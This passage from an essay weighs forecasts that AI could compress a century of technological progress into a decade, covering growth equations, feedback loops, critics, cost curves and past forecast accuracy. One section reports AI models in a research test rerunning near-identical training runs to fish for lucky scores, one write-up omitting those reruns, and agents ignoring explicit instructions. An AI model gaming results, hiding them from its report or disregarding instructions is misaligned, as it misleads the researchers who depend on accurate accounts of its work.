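From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last. After 100 years of expansion at constant speed, doubling the volume reached takes another 26 years, and after 1,000 years it takes another 260. Growth slows further when the expansion reaches the top and bottom of the Milky Way's thin disc, because it can then spread only along the disc until it reaches other galaxies.

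Ord notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Growth through space has a definite limit because the universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for any ship to reach. Armstrong and Sandberg describe probes that travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light, but even these could never reach more than about four billion galaxies.

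## Predicting a century of progress in a decade

One slow step, such as a drug trial, can stall a single technology, but a forecast about technology as a whole is harder to refute this way because fast fields can make up for slow ones. Amodei's compressed century covered biology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the same kind of forecast for all of science and technology. They think AI will probably drive a hundred years of progress, at the average pace of the last century, in less than ten.

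To convey how fast that is, they replay the last century at ten times its real speed, starting in 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and people walk on the Moon in 1929. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than particle physics and drug development.

Their ten years start soon after "parity", the point at which AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires. They expect parity within two decades and perhaps much sooner.

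### How fast research effort could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to contribute as much. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of given ability takes a tenth as much computing and the computing available to run models grows 2.5-fold. They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster, which is the ratio of 2,400 per cent to 4 per cent. Comparing doubling times gives a more conservative figure of roughly 80 times faster, since human effort doubles about every 18 years and AI effort about every 11 weeks.

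The evidence for the tenfold yearly fall in cost is mainly prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. The theoretical support is weaker. The paper states that doubling the efficiency of training roughly halves the cost of running a model, but one of its footnotes implies that halving the cost takes a fourfold gain in efficiency. If the footnote is right, AI effort would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

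Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing grows about tenfold a year. Even if spending on hardware stopped growing, they expect better chips and algorithms to cut the cost of a given task at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

They caution that each growth rate is uncertain and that the errors compound. At fivefold growth a year instead of tenfold, a decade would bring a ten-millionfold increase instead of a ten-billionfold one. They add that more capable AIs may need much more computing per copy. Competition between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity may absorb much of the increase, and developers may use much of it for research or simulations instead of running more models.

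MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative scenario, training runs have already reached the limits of the power supply, but algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient and the computing used to run models grows a thousandfold, so research effort rises ten-millionfold. (A later passage gives ten-billionfold, which doesn't match their table.) In the aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up its own improvement, and research effort rises a hundred-trillionfold.

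The conservative scenario still needs a lot of electricity. If chips keep getting 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, a thousandfold increase in computing over a decade takes about 35 times as much power. This demand doesn't contradict the scenario, because developers can spread the work of running models over many sites more easily than they can spread a single training run, but meeting it would require new power stations.

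### Turning effort into ideas

More research effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much it brings with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

*g* = *αS*^*λ*/*A*^*β*.

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the current level of technology and *α* is a constant. Economists usually measure *A* by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

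The exponent *λ* accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes make the same discovery or get in one another's way. If *λ* is 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast.

The exponent *β* allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If *β* is 2.4, then each time the level of technology doubles, the same researchers improve it about a fifth as fast. Consistent with this, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the pace of progress stayed roughly constant.

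With these values, increasing the number of researchers by 4 per cent a year produces steady technological growth of 1.25 per cent a year. A century at that rate multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5, so the forecast is that AI could bring the same improvement in ten years.

Suppose research effort roughly doubles every year, rising a thousandfold over a decade. After allowing for duplicated work, the decade contains as much research as 341 years at the starting level of effort. But ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so it improves only 2.7-fold, which would normally take 81 years. Bloom's group also fitted the historical data with *λ* = 1, meaning no duplication, and *β* = 3.1. With those values, the same rise in effort brings 102 years of progress.

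| Rise in research effort over ten years | Years of normal progress if *λ* = 0.75, *β* = 2.4 | Years of normal progress if *λ* = 1, *β* = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (normal growth) | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 81 | 102 |
| 10-millionfold (conservative scenario) | 280 | 310 |
| 100-trillionfold (aggressive scenario) | 660 | 700 |

The two columns are close. For a given *λ*, the value of *β* does not change the number of years, because harder ideas also slow progress in the ordinary century used for comparison.

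MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress in a decade needs effort to rise 600-fold or more, assuming that it jumps 21.5-fold on the first day and then grows by 40 per cent a year. If effort grows steadily instead, it must rise about 2,700-fold with the first set of values and 900-fold with the second. The difference hardly matters to their argument, since even their conservative scenario supplies thousands of times more.

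A more serious problem is that the forecast applies Bloom's estimates, which come from a 20-fold rise in the number of researchers over 90 years, to a ten-millionfold rise in ten years. Nobody has seen how much effort is duplicated at that scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that *λ* may be closer to 1 for AI, because part of the apparent duplication among people came from less able researchers entering the field. But millions of copies of one model may also have the same ideas and the same blind spots, which would lower *λ*.

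### Laboratories that do not multiply

The calculation so far counts only thinking as research effort. To allow for experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into thinking, *C*, and physical labour and equipment, *P*, and combine them as *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3. The exponent 0.7 is roughly labour's share of spending on research and development. If *P* never grows, a thousandfold rise in thinking raises research effort only 126-fold. With *λ* at 0.75, the decade produces 46 years of progress instead of 81.

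They allow for such obstacles by raising the thinking required tenfold, to 10,000 times the starting level. With steady growth and no new equipment, that much thinking would produce roughly 72 years of progress rather than 100, so the allowance looks too small. The ten-millionfold rise in the conservative scenario would still produce roughly 170 years of progress.

However, the formula rests on the generous assumption that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With ten million times as much thinking, the formula gives about 79,000 times as much research effort, even with no extra microscopes or hospital beds. In medicine, the slow steps limit the overall speed-up no matter how much thinking goes into the other steps, and the formula doesn't include such a limit.

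In a footnote that credits the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a less generous version. AI researchers first do the work that can be done in parallel, then spend more and more time waiting for experiments that must happen in sequence, so the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Even if ideas never get harder to find, a ten-millionfold rise in effort makes progress only about 13 times faster by the end of the decade. The pace averages about seven times normal, which gives about 70 years of progress in the decade. They concede that the case for a century of progress is no longer clear on this version, especially if ideas do get harder to find.

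In reply to the worry about experiments, they argue that old data may hold undiscovered results and that simulations can replace some tests. AIs could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most informative experiments. They add that the forecast is about average progress, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could fulfil it even if medicine made none.

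This last reply makes the forecast a weaker claim. A century of average progress that came mostly from mathematics and software would be remarkable, but it wouldn't include a century's worth of new medicines. The average is also hard to define, because a field that becomes very productive often shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this complicates the calculation.

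### When growth runs away

In the aggressive scenario, AI improves the AI that does the research. Ord analysed this feedback loop in August 2026, starting from an equation that many economists use:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

where *A* now measures the capability or efficiency of AI. If *r* is 1, the growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each takes less time, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. For example, if *A* grows by 10 per cent a year at its present size, 20 per cent at twice that size and 40 per cent at four times, it becomes infinite after ten years.

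Jones's equation indicates which of these to expect. If research effort is the available computing power multiplied by AI's efficiency, and computing power stays fixed, then *r* equals 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*. With the values for the whole economy, *λ* is far smaller than *β*, and growth peters out. Studies of particular kinds of software have found much better returns to research, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that progress in AI software would accelerate at about even.

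Ord's main objection to equations of this kind is that they treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test an AI before it can help build its successor, so this loop has a generation time, as factories do. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are.

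Runaway growth in the strict sense requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time. Cycles of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet this condition because they add up to two years, while cycles of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't shrink fast enough, and their sum has no limit. Ord proves that once the condition holds, even a small fixed improvement in each cycle is enough, so runaway growth depends much more on how quickly the cycles shorten than on the size of each improvement.

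Ray Solomonoff, who devised the ideal learner described earlier, gave an example in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. After four years, their speed would be infinite. Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months, because a factory has to make the new chips. After four years, the computers would be only 32 times faster than at the start. From then on their speed would grow 16-fold a year, so by the end of year ten they would be more than 500 million times faster.

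The example shows that Ord's result rules out infinity but still allows growth far faster than any institution could follow. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of AI progress every year.

Ord estimates that generation times range from seconds for better scaffolding (the software around a model), to months for better initial training of a model, to decades for designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. The shortest loops could repeat very often, but they would probably run out of improvements quickly if the model itself didn't change. He therefore thinks AI progress would probably accelerate for a while, settle into faster exponential growth as generation times reach their minimum, and then level off.

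### Six places to stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which AI progress could level off:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose a game that starts unfairly and cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- **Intelligence per unit of resources.** The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it is slow.
- **The kind of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
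- **The kind of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far from the best use of the same computing.
- **Training data.** Nobody has recorded much of what experts know, so an AI may lack the material to learn some skills.
- **The starting point.** The first AI in the chain may have flaws that stop it from building much better successors.

Only the first of these ceilings is the one that physics and mathematics set on any mind. Ord complains that people often assume an intelligence explosion would reach that ceiling, and then reason as if the resulting AI were perfectly rational or omniscient. The explosion could stop much lower. The lower ceilings are also easier to raise, since a new kind of chip or algorithm would remove two of them. But an AI stuck at one of those two may not be able to invent the chip or algorithm it needs.

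None of the six rules out a century of progress in a decade. Progress that fast would require a very large increase in research effort, which could come from many copies of an AI no better than a good scientist.

### The shape of a curve depends on the ruler

Ord also warns that whether progress is "accelerating" or "exponential" depends as much on how it is measured as on the progress itself. When chess ratings rise in a straight line, the odds of winning rise exponentially (see the earlier discussion of hard computations), and neither scale is more correct than the other.

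Reliability is a starker example. A system that gets 90 per cent of tasks right fails on average once in ten tasks. At 99 per cent it fails once in a hundred, and at 99.9 per cent once in a thousand. As the success rate approaches 100 per cent, the average number of tasks between failures goes to infinity, but this means only that the system stops making mistakes on those tasks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a popular estimate of the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Ord points out that this figure could go to infinity while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, because the tasks don't test for them.

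If a measure goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, so this one conclusion does not depend on which of the two is used. But a few years of data cannot show that this will happen, because it depends on how returns behave at levels nobody has reached. Growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months looks like a runaway process, but if the pattern continues, the quantity never reaches infinity.

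### Normal technology, weak evidence and a rounder ball

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the forecast. They expect AI to change the world over decades, about as much as electricity or the internet did. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products, and argue that adoption has its own speed limits. Factories, for example, took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and the big gains came only when they rearranged the factory around many small motors.

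MacAskill and Moorhouse calibrate their equation on productivity, which rises only when firms put ideas to use. If adoption stays at human speed, discoveries may accumulate without a matching rise in measured progress. They could reply that their forecast is about discoveries, and that a fixed lag of a few years before people use them would delay the century of progress in a decade but not prevent it. A better reply is that AI could also do much of the adopting, by redesigning factories and training their staff. That seems plausible for a software company, but much less so for a hospital, a court or a power grid.

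The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not given the strong evidence needed for a claim as extraordinary as sustained, accelerating growth. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that any step that resists improvement becomes a bottleneck, and that physical limits eventually stop any exponential growth. He adds that decades of exponential growth in computing have brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess.

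The last point depends on how progress is measured, as Ord showed. The others are stronger, but they count mainly against the aggressive scenario. The conservative scenario's equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and it has no self-improving loop, but it still yields more than a century of progress. Thorstad can still demand evidence that the equation holds so far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. MacAskill and Moorhouse have no good answer to that, because no such evidence exists yet.

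François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of machine reasoning, makes a different objection. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills, and argues that this ratio has an optimum. On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, with little left to gain once the ball is nearly round. Chollet suggests that the cleverest people are already not far from this optimum, though he grants that machines would have other advantages, such as speed and memory.

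An optimum quite likely exists, and the universal AI of Genewein and colleagues is one way to define it, but the analogy gives no way to measure how close people are to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that evolution shaped human brains for survival, not science, and that a brain learns from far less data in a lifetime than it would need to make the best use of its size. Chollet also concedes most of what the forecast needs. A million scientists of ordinary brilliance who think ten times faster and never forget would be a huge addition to research, even if none was more intelligent than Einstein.

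### Whether AI speeds up research yet

AI research is the best place to look for early signs, because its experiments run on computers. The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had never seen the human method, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

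On a generous reading, Sol's best method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and over equal training time it achieved 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 wrote in its notes was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left out the reruns. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, also fell short of the human method's gain, so the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as in coming up with one.

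This was a single invention, and better models have appeared since, but a second test had a similar result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, describes "shadow evaluations", in which AI agents work on the central question of an unpublished paper and its authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering on two papers, but the authors rejected both results. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

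The companies' own figures look much more impressive. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In October the company reported that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. AI agents at OpenAI do 3.1 working days of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

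Such figures measure the inputs to research, not its output. METR examined the output at Anthropic in a November 2026 report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from it that AI has roughly doubled the speed of the company's research. He sees this as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. The doubling happened without a shortage of computing for experiments, which counts against the view that experiments would block any speed-up, but he thinks a shortage could still slow research later. In a revised version, Davidson added that he was taking METR's report at face value.

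One would expect a gap between 45 times the code and twice the speed if writing code was only part of the work. If it took half of researchers' time and became instantaneous, research would go twice as fast. A doubling is also well short of the tenfold speed-up the forecast needs, even though this field suits AI unusually well.

Even the doubling may have another cause. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's report, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. The cause then was large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model to reason by rewarding right answers. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar, so it may come from the same technique, adopted later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports the explanation for 2024, since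 it found that progress sped up on three of its four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

### A sudden bend in the curve

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, teaches the model to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that progress in prediction underlies most other progress in AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

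Loss doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The measures now also disagree in the other direction, with loss showing a bend that two capability indices don't, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

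The bend could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test text.

If the bend is real, AI doing research could have caused it, but so could a backlog of human work. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues for the backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A rough calculation shows that such a backlog could be large enough to explain the bend. If research had produced enough progress all along for a fall of 0.045 a year, but two years of it reached no model until February 2026, the following nine months would deliver 2.75 years of progress, or a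 fall of about 0.12. Nine months at the new rate gives about the same fall.

The two explanations predict different things for 2027. A company can use up a backlog only once, so if human work caused the faster fall in loss, the fall should soon slow to roughly its old pace. If loss keeps falling at the new rate or faster, the backlog will no longer explain it.

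## What the cases share, where they differ and how to judge a claim

Data from 2027 should help show whether AI is speeding up AI research. Most technology forecasts can't be tested that early, so people have to judge them on other grounds. The eight cases can help, because their obstacles differ in how firm they are and in how much they could be reduced by additional thinking.

### The eight cases side by side

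The limits in the table include laws of physics, theorems, conjectures and records of failure. A record of failure is the weakest of these, because it shows only that nobody has succeeded yet.

| Case | What binds | Does more thought loosen it? | Kind of limit | How forecasters have erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Heat and wiring in silicon chips | Yes, through new kinds of hardware | Law, but far beyond present chips | Too low on ordinary chips, too high on reversible ones |
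| Discovery of physical laws | Signals that no instrument has recorded | Only if old records already contain the signal | Theorem: finite data carry finite information | Too high on what a few images reveal |
| Weather forecasting | Small errors that grow | A little, up to a few weeks ahead | Conjecture, backed by a physical argument | Too low on forecasts learned from data |
| Hard computations | The number of steps | Yes, wherever a faster method exists | Theorems and conjectures | Too confident in both directions |
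| Molecular manufacturing | No known path from present tools | Perhaps, by saving rounds of experiment | Record of failure | Too early, by years or decades |
| Medicine | Slow trials in living people | Partly, through better drugs and markers | Record of failure and delay | Too high on individual drugs |
| Self-expanding industry | Building times, then materials and heat | Partly, through faster construction | Law for heat and light, experience for building times | No test yet |
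| A century of progress in a decade | Whichever input grows too slowly | Partly, by replacing some experiments | Conjecture about how effort becomes progress | No test yet |

Physical law is the firmest limit on technology, but it rarely determines when a technology arrives. AI chips could become thousands of times more efficient before they reached Landauer's limit, and bowhead whales show that physical law allows a mammal to live for 200 years. Physical laws tightly constrain only a few things, such as large electric motors, long-distance messages and the waste heat from energy use on Earth. Premise 1 is therefore usually easy to establish.

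The time it takes to find out whether an idea works separates the cases better. A computer can check a short proof in about a second, so one line of work could run 300 million checks in a decade. If testing a microscope tool takes ten minutes, a decade allows about half a million tests. A decade is also long enough for five to ten rounds of building a factory and learning from it, or for one full trial of a treatment for ageing. This difference helps explain why AI had disproved a famous conjecture about computation by late 2026, while the FDA had not yet approved an AI-discovered drug.

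Fast feedback doesn't guarantee progress, though. Meteorologists check their forecasts against the weather every day, but there is probably little room to extend useful forecasts beyond a few weeks. Chipmakers still have a lot of room to improve, even though each new manufacturing process takes years. Anyone predicting a technology's progress needs to estimate both how long each round of feedback takes and how much room for improvement is left.

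### Six limits on any superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues drew up a more general list of six limits that would apply to any superintelligence. The cases include an example of each.

| Limit | What it covers | Case that shows it best |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, and the bounds on heat, speed and memory in computers | Computers |
| Real time | Experiments on bodies, economies or weather that nobody can simulate precisely enough | Medicine |
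| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that nobody could make, and the time, energy and materials that building takes | Molecular manufacturing |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements | Weather forecasting |
| Complexity theory | Problems that take too many steps | Hard computations |
| Logic | The halting problem, and Gödel's proof that some mathematical truths escape any given set of axioms | Hard computations |

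The researchers admit that it is hard to use this list to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

The six limits leave a lot undecided, as ageing shows. None of them rules out a cure. The limit on real time means that trials will take years, but it doesn't determine how many trials a cure will need, and that number could decide whether it arrives in 2040 or 2140. Restoring the old climate depends mostly on how much energy and machinery people can supply, but some of the old biodiversity may be impossible to restore, because no intelligence can recover the genome of an extinct species if every trace of its DNA has gone.

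The list also covers only theoretical limits, not cost, permission or demand. An AI might run into those much sooner, or get stuck at one of the lower limits Ord described, such as the best possible silicon chip.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Past forecasts provide a different kind of evidence. In the chapter that Fabius Maximus excerpts, Arthur C. Clarke divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have the relevant facts but refuse to accept the conclusion. In a failure of imagination, they reason correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered.

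Clarke's example of a failure of nerve was Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer who argued that people would not fly in machines heavier than air. His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. He noted that even the condor was said to fly with difficulty after a heavy meal. He thought a machine small enough for a watch case might well fly, but he doubted that a machine of any size could carry a person.

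The law about weight and area is correct, but Newcomb's calculation leaves out speed, so he showed only that large machines can't fly slowly. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed through the air, so the doubled machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. This takes about 1.4 times as much engine power per kilogram, which petrol engines could supply. Airliners weighing more than 500 tonnes now fly on the same principle.

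Newcomb was more careful than Clarke's account suggests. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he limited his claim to "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force". An earlier article, *Is the Airship Coming?*, made the answer depend first of all on new scientific discoveries. Today in Science History quotes him as thinking, in October 1903, that the twentieth century would quite likely find forces that let people fly between continents. Even with these qualifications, his argument fails, because the Wright brothers flew eight weeks later in a machine of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine, all of which he knew about.

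Newcomb also relied on a record of failure. He wrote that people almost never solve a problem their predecessors could not solve unless they discover something their predecessors had no conception of. Computer scientists used similar reasoning to defend the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the reasoning failed there too.

Clarke cited Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", as an example of a failure of imagination. Rutherford did not allow for a nuclear reaction that would release more energy than it took to start. Chemists discovered such a reaction, uranium fission, in 1938, a year after Rutherford died. The first chain reaction ran in Chicago in 1942.

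The two failures call for different precautions. Someone could have caught Newcomb's mistake in 1903 by asking what his calculation held fixed. Checking Rutherford's sums would not have revealed his mistake, because it depended on facts that nobody knew yet. The only protection against that kind of mistake is to leave some probability for undiscovered facts.

Clarke also discussed Charles Babbage, who worked out the principles of a programmable computer in the nineteenth century but never finished the machine. Clarke blamed the lack of precise machine tools. Engineers at London's Science Museum have since built a working version of one of Babbage's simpler calculators, keeping to the precision available in his day, which suggests that money and management may have mattered as much as tools. Whatever the cause, no one built a working programmable computer until the 1940s, even though Babbage's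 design was sound.

### What larger samples show

Clarke summed up his examples in the law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible and very probably wrong when calling it impossible.

Clarke's sample is biased because he picked experts who had been wrong. Correct claims of impossibility are seldom retold. The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines, and no one has built a working one since. Of the two kinds of claim in Clarke's law, claims of impossibility are also easier to refute. A single flight refutes the claim that flight is impossible, but no number of failures refutes the claim that it is possible, because its supporters can always wait longer. Any collection of refuted forecasts will therefore contain too many pessimistic ones.

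*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared a broader sample of predictions, made by Americans in those fifty years, with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

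The best-known later test concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations as very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes Richard Albright's scoring of the list, in which eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). About 45 of the hundred forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

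The forecasters had expected far more. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds between five to one against and five to one on, or a chance of about 17 to 83 per cent. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each of the main hundred a chance of more than 83 per cent. He calls this huge overconfidence, but notes that many of the forecasts were vague and that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 for comparison.

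*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while other fields did much worse. Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best forecasts, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

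A list of expected innovations leaves out what its writers failed to expect, so it reveals optimism better than pessimism. The economist John Kay (1998) considers both in *the future is not what it used to be*. He argues that anyone who had projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large exception. He adds that some of the missing technologies, such as automated grocery stores, were feasible but unwanted.

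This matches the eight cases fairly well. Forecasters have tended to expect too little where the product is information and too much where somebody has to rearrange matter or heal a body. The pattern has exceptions. For example, many computer scientists expected a faster way to multiply matrices than mathematics allows. The pattern also comes from a period when computers improved much faster than the tools for handling matter. If AI improves those tools quickly, the pattern might not last.

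### Forecasting from cost curves

Forecasters do better when they predict the cost of something already on sale. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they made forecasts from every possible past date by assuming that the average change over the previous five years would continue, then compared the forecasts with what happened. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

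Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year. The shocks never wear off, so errors build up. For a forecast *τ* years ahead based on *m* yearly changes, the average squared error is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error in the logarithm is five times as large at ten years as at one, and nine times as large at 20. The real errors grew at about this rate, but they were larger throughout than the simple model implies because good and bad years tended to come in runs. At the longest ranges, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

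Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, reaching $0.82 per watt in 2013. Continuing the trend gives about $0.15 in 2030, and they estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that the price that year would be no lower than in 2013. By 2024, modules were already selling for around $0.10 per watt.

The test has its own selection problem. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone judging a new technology doesn't know whether it will behave like the ones they kept or the ones they dropped. Even experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

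Past data also give little indication of how fast costs would fall if industry grew rapidly. The method above resembles Moore's law, because costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two and finds that their errors are highly correlated. This is unsurprising, since both rules give the same forecast when production grows steadily. But if robots made total production double every year instead of every three years, costs would fall three times as fast under Wright's law and no faster under Moore's.

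Neither rule can predict when someone will first make a new technology. The tests covered only technologies that already existed and had a price, unlike a nanofactory or a cure for ageing.

### Questions to ask about a claim

A forecaster should first state the claim precisely enough for a stranger to tell whether it has come true. Albright's judges disagreed most about vaguely worded forecasts, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit. The cases suggest five questions to ask next.

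1. Does a law of physics or a proved theorem forbid the capability? If one seems to, check what it assumes, since Newcomb's law assumed a fixed speed.
2. Does an existence proof or a worked design support it? Note how far the example is from the target, as a long-lived whale is from a 60-year-old patient, and whether any exploratory engineering covers the path as well as the finished machine.
3. What must somebody still measure, because no existing record contains it?
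4. How long is the longest chain of serial steps? Estimate the number of rounds and the time each one takes, then ask which rounds better thinking could remove.
5. What resources does it need, and whose permission? Compare the quantities with what exists today.

The last task is to state a probability and a range of dates. A simple way is to estimate the chance that the capability is achievable, then multiply it by the chance that, if it is, somebody achieves it by a given date. Splitting a claim into many more steps is risky, because people who fail at one step often find another route, and multiplying many guesses can make anything look unlikely.

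The record of past forecasts is a useful check on the result. Over 33 years, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true about half as often as they expected. Anyone who feels 90 per cent sure of an invention three decades away should probably lower that figure a good deal, though less for computing than for other fields.

### A superconductor at room temperature

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance. All known superconductors need cold, enormous pressure or both. One that needed neither could reduce losses in power lines and make powerful magnets much cheaper to run.

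Suppose somebody claims that AI will lead to a room-temperature superconductor by 2040. The claim would succeed if a material superconducted at 293 kelvin (20 °C) and ordinary pressure, and a second laboratory reproduced the result. Making a cable from the material would be a separate, harder target.

| Material | Pressure | Superconducts below | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Ordinary | 4.2 K | Measured in 1911 |
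| Magnesium diboride | Ordinary | 39 K | Measured |
| Lithium–gold hydride | Ordinary | 91–116 K | Calculated |
| Mercury-based copper oxide | Ordinary | 133 K | Measured in 1993 |
| The same oxide, squeezed and released | Ordinary | 151 K | Measured in 2026 |
| Lanthanum hydride | 190 gigapascals | 260 K | Measured |
| The target | Ordinary | 293 K | – |

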